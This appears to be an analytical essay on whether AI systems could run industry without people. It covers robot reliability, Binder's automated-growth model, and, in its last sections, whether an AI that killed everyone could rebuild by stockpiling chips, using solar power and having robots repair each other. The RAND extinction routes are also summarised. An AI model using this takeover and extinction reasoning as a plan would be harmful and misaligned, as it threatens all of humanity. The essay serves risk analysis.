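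Most of these robots still don't do industrial work. Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint still describes the industrial uses as proofs of concept. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which says more than 70% of shipments had industrial or commercial uses. The two findings may be compatible if Smart Analytics Global counts a robot that performs in a theme park as commercial.

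### Specialised machines

Robots that look nothing like people could run much of the AI production stack. Robot arms are usually cheaper and more reliable than humanoids at a fixed task, and some machines counted as humanoids, such as Galbot's G1, have two arms on a wheeled base. China's State Grid, which runs most of the country's power network, plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations. AI systems would need machines like these to maintain their own power supply.

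Engineers could also adapt the work to the robots, as SoftBank did with its cable-free server rack. Binder points out that if an engineer can mount a tool on a robot's arm, the robot doesn't have to grip the tool and pull its trigger.

Lee also expects specialised robots to do most of the work, but he concludes that AI systems will still depend on people. He thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it when it breaks, which is a good arrangement for the company. The leftover jobs are also scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person on site.

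This is why Lee watches humanoids closely. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. He concedes that many cheap, reliable humanoids could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people adapted machines for them, for example with bigger knobs. If such humanoids were built in large numbers, he would expect self-sufficiency much sooner.

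### Who repairs the robots

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. Binder suggests a robot might replace a worker who costs $30 an hour. At that rate, Lee's robot would do about $5,000 worth of work in a week if it ran around the clock, so it would lose money if each repair cost more than that.

Without people, robots would have to do the repairs, and the repair robots would break down too. Suppose a robot works for T hours between repairs and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, including the labour of making the spare parts. Then repairs take up this share of all the work that the robots do:

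repair share = r / T

For robots that work around the clock, the shares are:

| Time between repairs | 20 hours of labour per repair | 80 hours of labour per repair |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 12% | 48% |
| One month | 3% | 11% |
| One year | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Slow robots make this worse. If they take twice as long as people, as UBTech's do, a repair that takes a person 80 hours would take a robot 160. Robots that broke down every week would then spend 95% of their time repairing each other.

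Lee thinks AI systems would need tens of millions of robots. If they needed only a thousand, he says, they could manage with robots that broke down every week and keep fixing them. But ten million such robots would need about 1.4 million repairs a day.

Makers publish little about how long their robots last. Figure reported no hardware failures in its 200-hour test, but three robots took turns. The parcel count fits one robot working at a time, in which case each would have worked for about 67 hours, well short of Lee's week. A better test is the 11 months that an earlier model, Figure 02, spent loading more than 90,000 parts in ten-hour shifts. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel* says that Figure used what it learned about the reliability of the forearm and wrist electronics when it designed the next model.

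Wires wear out too, because they bend whenever a joint moves. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once per parcel, at the rate parcels were handled in Figure's test, would reach 20 million bends in less than two years.

Replacing a wire inside a robot's wrist is delicate work that depends heavily on touch, so it may be among the last jobs that robots learn. Until they can do it, building more robots wouldn't help much. If everyone died, a fleet of robots that each lasted about a week would mostly stop working within a few weeks, whether it had a thousand robots or ten million.

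## A fully automated US economy, calculated from trade between industries

A new factory today is of little use without people to staff it, and factories can't produce more people. If robots could do every physical job, including repairing each other, factories could produce their own workers, which could then build more factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder calculates how fast such a fully automated economy could grow.

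He assumes from the start that machines do all the work, and otherwise leaves technology as it is. His result estimates how fast such an economy could grow and is no evidence about when anyone will build one. Economic theory points in the same direction. According to Trammell and Korinek, fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

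### What each industry buys from the others

Binder's method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It starts from a record of what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder writes that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

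The US government still compiles these tables from a survey of businesses every five years. The latest detailed set covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 industries from it. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out.

In Binder's calculation, an industry's output can go to three places. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment and buildings. For the fastest possible growth he sets household consumption and exports to zero. The balance is then:

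(I − A − D)x = gBx

- x is the yearly output of each industry.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is simply total output.
- A is the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its output.
- D is the amount of each good it needs every year to replace what wears out, again per unit of output.
- B is the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, meaning the stock of equipment and buildings.
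- g is the growth rate.

The left side is what remains after running and maintaining the economy for a year. The right side is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at the rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which the two sides can balance. John von Neumann, whose theory of self-copying machines NASA's team used, also worked out how to calculate it. Only one mix of industries reaches this rate, and the calculation also gives that mix.

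### An economy with two industries

A made-up economy that produces only machinery and energy shows how the equation works. All its capital is machinery, which wears out at 5% a year.

| | Per unit of machinery output | Per unit of energy output |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machinery needed as capital | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Capital worn out each year | 0.04 | 0.08 |

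Energy isn't part of the capital stock, so the two industries use up all the energy they produce. If m is machinery output and e is energy output, then e = 0.2m + 0.1e, so the economy makes 2 units of energy for every 9 of machinery.

At that size, production uses up 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 units of machinery a year. The capital stock is 9 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.6 = 10.4 units, of which 0.52 wears out. That leaves 9 − 1.1 − 0.52 = 7.38 units of new machinery to add to a stock of 10.4, so:

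g = 7.38 / 10.4 ≈ 0.71 a year

A quantity that grows continuously at the rate g doubles in about 0.69/g years, so this economy doubles in about a year.

If energy needs twice as much capital, 3.2 units instead of 1.6, the capital stock rises to 13.6 units and yearly wear to 0.68. That leaves 7.22 units for expansion, so g falls to 7.22 / 13.6 ≈ 0.53, a doubling in 1.3 years. A small industry can slow the whole economy if it ties up enough capital. Energy is less than a fifth of this economy's output, but doubling its capital needs cuts growth by a quarter.

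### How fast the real economy could double

Binder finds that with free labour and plants keeping their present hours, the US economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Many plants stand idle for much of the week. The rate would be 0.85 if they all ran round the clock with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, and 1.38 if no machine ever stopped. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these last two rates. He repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries at present hours, using coarser tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data look unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

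Labour wouldn't really be free, because the economy would have to build robots and the chips to control them. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid costs $30,000, about what its car-like parts suggest, and does work worth $30 an hour. Its payback time, if it works around the clock, is:

$30,000 / ($30 × 8,760 hours) = 0.11 years, or six weeks

For both robot control and office work, he uses an existing estimate that a quadrillion operations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight accelerators would replace about 130 workers and cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

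The robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy can't double that quickly because each new robot also needs a factory to work in, metal to work on and a power supply. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Including both industries lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79.

If robots cost ten times as much and their work needed ten times as much computing, the rate would fall to 0.46 and the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18, though Binder has since written that a tenfold rise would not matter significantly. The computing needed could be higher still, since the plausible range for the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

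The tenfold case gives some idea of how much unreliable robots would matter. The yearly cost of keeping a machine in a growing economy is roughly its price times the sum of the growth rate and the wear rate. If robots wear out at 15% a year, like other equipment, a $300,000 robot costs 300,000 × (0.46 + 0.15) ≈ $183,000 a year. A $30,000 robot would cost the same per year if it had to be replaced about every nine weeks. So the economy would still double in under two years even if robots were rather flimsy, as long as robots could make all the replacements.

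Binder then adds costlier mining and energy, building delays and household consumption, one after another:

| Added to the model | Growth rate, plants running round the clock | Doubling time | Doubling time if no machine ever stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 7 months |
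| Building and installation delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 9 months |
| About half of output goes to people | 0.32 | 26 months | 15 months |

Delays do less harm than one might expect. Suppose an economy would grow at the rate a if new capital started work immediately, but each piece takes τ years to start. Its growth rate is then the solution of:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a is 0.8, a delay of half a year lowers the growth rate to 0.59, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.38. Even at 0.38, the economy doubles in under two years. Binder's estimate uses average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He leaves out the long queues for equipment such as transformers because they reflect order backlogs, not building time.

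Most ores would last long enough. Copper is the main concern, since miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. But mining is a small industry, and Binder calculates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first few doublings. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most wiring.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the prices Binder expects for 2030, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year, doubling every year and a half. With nuclear power, the rate would be 0.50 a year.

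The solar figure looks optimistic. A data centre that runs day and night on solar power needs batteries for about sixteen hours a day, and factories on the same schedule would need them for about as long. The factories could close after dark, but the faster growth rates depend on their staying open.

### The first few years

All of these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, and today's US economy is far from that mix. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The machine tools needed to make more machine tools are also scarce.

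Binder modelled the transition with 71 broader industries. Electricity generation is already large and needs a lot of capital, so it takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which Binder considers broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates for robot factories. Binder also thinks factories might employ more people during the early boom, because demand for machinery would jump before there were enough robots to meet it.

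Later growth could be faster than one doubling a year. Today's production methods save on labour because it is expensive, but Binder estimates that robots would do the same work for about 8% of the wage. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices, drivers' cabs and personnel departments, replaces durable machines with cheap ones that wear out sooner, and brings back some older methods. For example, a steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne, so the older design might suit robot labour better. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

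Older, simpler production methods would also help AI systems operate without people, because the systems would have less specialised machinery to maintain. Such methods can make steel and aluminium but not chips or robots, which in Binder's model have to come from the 2017 economy.

### Forethought's two rougher estimates

Forethought estimated the same thing with much less data. Its more reliable method compares the value factories produce with the value of their capital. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently by mistake). If all that value were new capital, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

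The calculation ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for them. Forethought also suggests that much better management by AI systems could make production two to four times as fast. Its final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

Forethought's other method calculates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the cost of the robot factory, because the factory lasts many years. An economy that doubled in five months would have to pay for new factories almost at once and build them in weeks. Allowing for this, and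 for cheaper engineering and management, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year or less, though it puts less weight on this method. Elsewhere in the same note, Forethought gives "a few years".

Forethought's estimates agree with Binder's but aren't independent of them. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting that it compare output with capital, and both of its methods assume full automation, as his does. Binder's calculation is much better than Forethought's because it traces the steel and electricity back through the whole supply chain.

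### Chips inside the averages

One reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder writes that predictions of slow growth are implicitly predictions that full automation won't happen. Other objections are to the calculation itself, and the most important one for AI systems concerns chips.

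The two-industry example shows how a small industry can slow down a whole economy. Chipmaking could be such an industry, but this would be hard to see in Binder's results because his capital data cover only about 70 broad industries. He applies each broad industry's average to all the detailed industries within it, 398 in total, so a leading chip fab, with its EUV machines, counts as no more capital-intensive than electronics manufacturing in general.

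Binder's other results suggest that this wouldn't change the growth rate much. If computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a year and a half. In the third part of the series, he gave each industry its own building time and added a start-up delay for industries such as chipmaking, and growth was still 0.68 a year. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output, so the economy could also spend several times as much on fabs and still grow quickly.

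A more serious problem seems to be that the tables record what a machine costs but not who knows how to make it. Binder also treats the economy as closed, so in his model American industry makes the equipment it now imports, using ordinary American methods. The model treats an EUV mirror that only Zeiss can polish as an ordinary purchase from the American machinery or optics industry. Anyone who agrees with Lee about tacit knowledge will think this skips the hardest part, although Binder could answer that full automation means AI systems have already learned what Zeiss knows.

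The equation also assumes that an economy half the size needs half of every input and grows just as fast, which is why Binder can write that his growth rate applies even to an economy built from scratch. But real industries have a minimum size. Half an EUV machine can't print chip patterns, and ASML needs most of its 5,000 subcontractors whether it sells ten machines a year or fifty. Binder's method therefore can't estimate the minimum size that NASA's team was missing.

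### Physical work that takes decades longer

Binder argues that AI systems able to do every remote job could also operate robots, so physical automation would follow soon after mental automation. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that it would come long after. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, can be harder for computers than mathematics. In Bara's illustrative example, office-type work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. He also considers the possibility that some physical tasks can never be automated.

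Bara gets the 80-year gap by assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and that the world's computing power grows by 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the two dates would be about 3 and 27 years away.

The assumption about physical work also looks too high. It amounts to about 140 H100s running at full capacity for each robot, whereas Figure's robots sort parcels with chips that fit inside their bodies. These robots can do only a few jobs, and harder ones may need far more computing, but probably not this much. Problems with data, touch and reliability seem more likely to cause a long delay. Growth models don't help much here because they don't all treat physical work separately. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, simulates gradual automation without separating manual from mental tasks.

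*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) forecasts much slower growth. In its model, every task is essential and the weakest link limits total output. Making steel a thousand times faster wouldn't produce more cars if painting them took as long as before. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American growth since 1950 and ran it forward. Output was only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without any acceleration. They describe these numbers as preliminary.

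Their model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks at once. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, because that would be most profitable. It adds that data from the past 40 years may be a poor guide to how AI systems will affect research. Both points seem right to the extent that AI systems differ from earlier machines, which is what the two sides disagree about. Binder's figure of one doubling a year doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's 4%, because his calculation starts after the last human task has been automated.

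### Slow adoption and regulation

Even after the technology works, companies may take years to adopt it. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. They are forecasting GDP, which Binder avoids because the prices used to calculate it would make little sense once machines made nearly everything. A country's output of machinery could double while its GDP rose much less.

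Binder argues that slow adoption matters little because nobody knows whether full automation of mental work will be possible in 2030 or 2050, and a delay of a few years is small compared with that uncertainty. This is true for a forecast of the century. But if people's safety depends on AI systems still needing them, the delay gives people more time to find out whether the systems can be trusted.

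*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine arguments against very fast growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it would stop it. He says that if one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would take the business, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In Forethought's interview, he similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable.

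Competition makes a permanent ban hard, but some part of the AI production stack may still be regulated. A fast-growing economy needs mines, power stations and chip plants together, so a government that blocked new ones could hold back much of the rest of the economy. Binder's model leaves out licences and planning disputes, and xAI's experience with its turbines in Mississippi suggests that such disputes cause delay even when a company moves very fast.

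Critics also point out that nothing like this has happened before. Supporters of explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution, when the growth rate of British income per person rose about fifteenfold. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks this is a weak precedent because economies then were so erratic that years of very fast growth were fairly common anyway. He estimates that a comparable jump today would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8% a year. This weakens the historical argument for explosive growth, but Binder doesn't rely on that argument.

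### A boom that would stop without people

Binder has a good answer to the worry that a few tasks will be hard to automate. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone whose job has been automated can move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. By then, he thinks, someone will probably have automated that task too.

His answer works for growth but not for independence from people. If H is the number of available workers as a share of today's workforce, and s is the share of the work that people still have to do, then the most the economy can produce, as a multiple of today's output, is:

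maximum output = H / s

With today's workforce, H is 1, so s = 0.05 gives a maximum of 20. If everyone dies, H is 0 and the maximum is also 0, however small s is.

| Share of essential work done by people | Possible growth with today's workforce | Output without people, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | None |
| 1% | 100-fold | None |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | None |
| 0% | No limit from labour | Continues |

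Automating the first 99.9% of the work therefore greatly increases growth but, by this measure, adds nothing to the ability to outlast humanity. How soon production would stop without people depends on which jobs they still do. If they run the control rooms of power stations, production could stop the same day. If they only replace worn wires inside robots' wrists, the robots might keep working for months.

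The share of work that people do is also a poor guide to self-sufficiency because it matters which work they do. As Binder points out, his automated economy doesn't need lawyers or babysitters. If people did 30% of the work, all of it teaching, nursing and singing, the economy could keep making chips without them. But it could not make the most advanced chips for long without the people at Zeiss, even if they did only 0.1% of the work and machines did the rest.

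The same formula shows why partial automation could still be dangerous. The United States has about 170 million workers, so an economy of today's size in which humans did 5% of the work would need about 8.5 million people. An economy a hundredth of that size would need about 85,000, if industry can shrink that far. That is still more than the hundreds or thousands of captives or helpers Cotra has in mind, but if humans did only 0.1% of the work, the smaller economy would need 1,700.

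Growth would eventually create strong reasons to automate the last tasks. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines never take over a small set of tasks, and the people who do them end up with nearly all of the economy's income. Any company that could replace those people would make a fortune. The incentive is weaker earlier, when automating the other 19 tasks has left many people looking for work and companies can hire them cheaply for the twentieth. Lee expects companies to settle for that arrangement.

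On Binder's timetable, electricity generation would be four times today's level after six years. If it then doubled every year, it would reach 20 times today's level after a little more than eight years, and workers would become scarce only around then. Governments that feared a pandemic, or AI systems that didn't want to depend on people, might automate the last tasks sooner, for reasons unrelated to wages.

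## If everyone died tomorrow: could AI rebuild from what is left?

If everyone died, an economy that still needed people would stop once its stocks ran out. But people would leave behind many working chips, solar panels and machines. If AI systems could rely on these until they learned to make more, they would have less reason to avoid killing everyone. They would also need to build less beforehand, so people would get less warning.

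The debate often starts from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died, humanity would have lost, but so would an AI system that still depended on people. It then considers several ways the system might avoid this problem.

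AI Impacts accepts that an AI system might work out how to do all the jobs itself, but argues that it couldn't be confident without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with perfect hands would help a lot but wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a trade.

An AI might practise first, but people would probably notice. AI Impacts adds that people might even ask for such a test, for example by telling a system to design self-copying space probes, a request AI Impacts considers obviously dangerous.

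An AI system might force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. But these workers live all over the world, and the system would need all the relevant ones to cooperate. AI Impacts thinks this is much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

An AI might also have no long-term goals, and so no need to survive. AI Impacts argues that such an AI would have less reason to seize resources and kill people. It still considers this a danger, though a lesser one, because some people commit murder-suicide.

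The point about practice is probably weaker than it looks. If chip companies pay for AI systems to run their fabs, the systems will get practice as part of ordinary business, and nobody will take it as a sign of an attack. The last answer also doesn't cover goals that don't require the system to survive. A system with a badly written instruction to minimise the warming that people cause could do so by killing everyone, and it would still meet that goal if it shut down a week later.

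Deterrence also depends on what the system expects to happen if it waits. Let p be its estimate of the chance that it could survive and pursue its goals after killing everyone now, and q its estimate of the chance that it could achieve them by leaving people alive for the time being. A system that cares only about those goals will hold back if:

q > p

If p is 20%, a system that puts q at 80% will wait. But a system that expects its developer to replace it next month might put q at 5%, and then a 20% chance of rebuilding looks better. Both numbers are the system's own estimates, so an overconfident system could kill everyone and then fail to rebuild, as AI Impacts argued.

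### One chip, some solar power and two robots

In a comment below the AI Impacts essay, a reader complains that it overstates the difficulties because it contains no attempt to solve them from the AI system's side. Steven Byrnes makes such an attempt in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that almost as soon as anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do more or less anything a person can, some of it will be able to survive indefinitely without people.

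In the discussion that followed, Byrnes imagined that everyone dies and one AI system is left, about as clever as John von Neumann and running on a chip connected to a solar panel. It controls two robots, which can build more robots from scavenged parts. Whenever they find another chip and solar panel, the system can run another copy of itself. Byrnes accepts that the copies would need a long time to learn to run a chip supply chain, but he thinks they could rely on the old chips for decades before needing one.

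The grid would probably fail within days, but solar panels last 25 years or more. An H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1.5 kilowatts. Under the assumptions used for the 100-megawatt solar site, running them around the clock would take about 6.5 kilowatts of panels, or eleven large ones, and 24 kilowatt-hours of batteries, which is less than many electric cars carry. Most home solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, so the robots would have to do some rewiring, which a competent electrician could do with ordinary parts.

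Ten million H100s would need about 65 gigawatts of solar panels. The world has more than 2,000 gigawatts, so there would be enough even if the robots could reach only a small fraction of them.

It is much less certain that one chip could run such a system. Today's best language models usually need several accelerators. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different, still undiscovered kind of AI that needs very little computing power. An H100 could do the work of about two people, based on the estimate Binder used for the brain. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, each copy would need about fifty H100s, and ten million H100s would support only 200,000 copies. That would still be a large engineering workforce, but two robots could not start the first new copy by retrieving a single chip.

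### How long the old chips would last

If accelerators fail at a steady rate f, the number still working after t years is:

N = N₀ × e^(−ft)

N₀ is the number of chips at the start. Ten million is a round number and probably too low, given that NVIDIA shipped six million Blackwell chips in a single year. Meta's Llama 3 training run would imply a failure rate of roughly 9% a year if every fault in a GPU or its memory had been permanent. At that rate, e^(−0.9), or 41%, of the chips would still work after ten years.

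The failure rate makes a big difference. *SSH-Net (2026)* analyses the records of 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22% failed at least once. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the machine for 1,127 GPUs and a serious memory error for 3,093. The records cover seven years, according to *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), so the rate would be about 3.5% a year if every GPU had served the whole time. The real rate was probably higher because some GPUs served for less time, although a memory error doesn't always put a GPU beyond repair.

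These figures are illustrative, and assume that all ten million accelerators run continuously and nobody repairs them:

| Failures per year | Where the rate comes from | Left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A guess for cool, careful running | 9.0 million | 8.2 million | 7.4 million |
| 3.5% | Titan | 7.0 million | 5.0 million | 3.5 million |
| 9% | Llama 3 training | 4.1 million | 1.7 million | 670,000 |
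| 17% | AI Impacts' working life, taken as an average of six years | 1.9 million | 360,000 | 67,000 |
| 60% | IBM's worst months | 25,000 | 61 | None |

The formula gives old and new chips the same chance of failing. If most chips wore out together at seven years, the table's estimates would be far too optimistic. The cluster of second-hand GPUs is some evidence against chips wearing out together, since its GPUs were already old and it lost only 6.25% of them in a year.

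AI systems could also slow the losses. Byrnes points out that if chips were irreplaceable, the systems would keep them free of dust and much cooler than companies do. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* describes overheating as a major cause of GPU failure. *SSH-Net* shows that in the Titan supercomputer, GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, presumably because the cooling air was warmer by the time it reached the top. Robots could also repair some failed accelerators with good parts from dead servers. If they revived half of them, the effective failure rate would fall from 9% to 4.5% a year, and 64% of the accelerators would be left after ten years.

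Switching most of the chips off would help far more. Suppose n accelerators run at any time and the other R sit in a cool, dry warehouse, where they fail at a much lower rate s. Robots replace each running chip that fails with a stored one. The reserve then lasts for:

t = (1/s) × ln(1 + sR / (fn))

If stored chips never fail, this becomes R / (fn). With ten million accelerators in total and a 9% failure rate for those in use:

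| Accelerators running at a time | Reserve lasts, if stored chips never fail | If 1% of stored chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 26 years | 23 years |
| 1 million | 100 years | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 1,100 years | 250 years |

If all ten million chips ran from the start, fewer than one million would be left after about 26 years. Nobody has kept electronics working for nearly 250 years, so readers shouldn't take the bottom row literally. But unless stored chips decay much faster than assumed here, a small and patient AI population would have many decades before it ran out of chips. Byrnes seems to be right about this, and AI Impacts' five to seven years is a poor guide to how long such a population could last.

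### Whether the robots would last

The robots are a more serious problem. Makers shipped only about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. If they worked for a year on average before developing a fault that no other robot could fix, about 360 would still be working after five years, leaving almost no robots to install the chips stored in the warehouse.

Building more robots from scrap solves this only if the robots build faster than they break. Suppose each robot builds b new ones a year and robots fail at a rate of d a year. On average, the population changes as:

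N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

If two robots take six months to build a third, b is 1. If robots last two years on average, d is 0.5 and the population doubles about every 17 months. If they last only six months on average, d is 2 and the population shrinks, however many chips and panels are left.

A very small group could also die out through bad luck even when b is greater than d. If each robot builds and fails independently of the others, the chance of this is:

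chance of dying out = (d / b)^N₀

With b at 1 and d at 0.5, a population that starts with two robots has a 25% chance of dying out, and one that starts with ten has a 0.1% chance. Losing a robot to a fall down the stairs could end Byrnes's scenario, but it would hardly matter to an AI system that started with a warehouse full of robots.

Robots made from salvaged car parts would probably be worse than the robots that made them. Suppose each generation builds only 70% as fast as the one before. If the first robots each build one robot a year, their copies each build 0.7 and the third generation 0.49, which is slightly less than the rate at which they fail. Building copies would also wear out the first robots. AI systems would do better to repair factory-made robots for as long as possible and restart a parts factory before those robots ran out.

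Byrnes thinks the robots could be crude, because cheap student-built ones without fingers can already cook a meal under remote control. His argument is reasonable for simple tasks like carrying panels but less convincing for repairs, since even the experienced trainers in Liuzhou often fail with modern humanoids. An AI system might become much better at controlling them, and it would have years to practise, but every failed attempt at replacing a wire risks breaking the robot.

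If an AI killed everyone while it had only the robots of late 2026, it probably wouldn't survive either. This could change well before there are enough robots to run the world's industry. A few thousand robots that could reliably repair each other might be enough to start rebuilding. There would be little warning, because a company that taught robots to repair other robots would look like any other company trying to cut its maintenance costs.

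### Making new chips slowly

The old chips would keep the AI systems running for a while, but the systems would still fail Cotra's test if they never learned to make new chips. If tacit knowledge is as important as Lee thinks, they would have to rediscover a lot of it, in fabs that nobody had cleaned or maintained for years. Some of the chemicals would also have expired, such as photoresist, which usually keeps for about a year at most.

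Byrnes replies that the real supply chain is so complicated because companies have optimised it for cost. AI systems that didn't mind waste could choose simpler methods. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern on the wafer with a narrow beam of electrons. It can draw finer lines than EUV machines can print, and the machines are much easier to build. The drawback is speed, because the beam has to draw every line while an EUV machine prints a whole die at once. The time to draw one layer is:

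time = D × A / I

D is the electric charge that the photoresist needs per square centimetre, A is the area to draw, and I is the beam current. With 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, 200 square centimetres of lines on a wafer and a current of 100 nanoamps, one layer takes 200,000 seconds, or more than two days. An EUV machine can print about 200 wafers an hour, so matching its output would take roughly 11,000 electron-beam machines.

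Byrnes imagines square-kilometre warehouses full of such machines, but a small AI population might not need anything that big. If it ran one million accelerators and 9% failed each year, it would have to replace 90,000 a year. That would take about 3,500 wafers if each held 60 dies and 43% of them worked. Patterning 20 fine layers on each wafer would require about 440 electron-beam machines running around the clock. Finer patterns usually need a weaker beam, and at a tenth of the beam current, the same work would require 4,400 machines.

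This leaves out memory chips and everything else in a fab, so with electron beams the AI systems could do without ASML and Zeiss but would still have to carry out most of the thousand steps. However, they could accept terrible yields and spend 50 years on the work, which no chip company could do.

### RAND's study of extinction

Yudkowsky's image leaves out the difficulty of killing everyone, which RAND examined in its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count catastrophes with survivors.

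They concluded that nuclear war would most likely not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible way to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI system would also have to find and kill people in communities that isolated themselves.

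Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. The AI system would have to get these gases made in secret and on an industrial scale.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the RAND study's overall view that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do great damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

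In all these scenarios, the AI system would have to do without human maintainers while many people were still alive. This is in some ways harder than Byrnes's scenario. Robots collecting solar panels would have to deal with survivors who wanted the panels for themselves, or who knew what had attacked them. The survivors would also be of little use as a workforce. If a pandemic killed 99.99% of people, evenly across the population, about eight of TSMC's 80,000 employees would be left.

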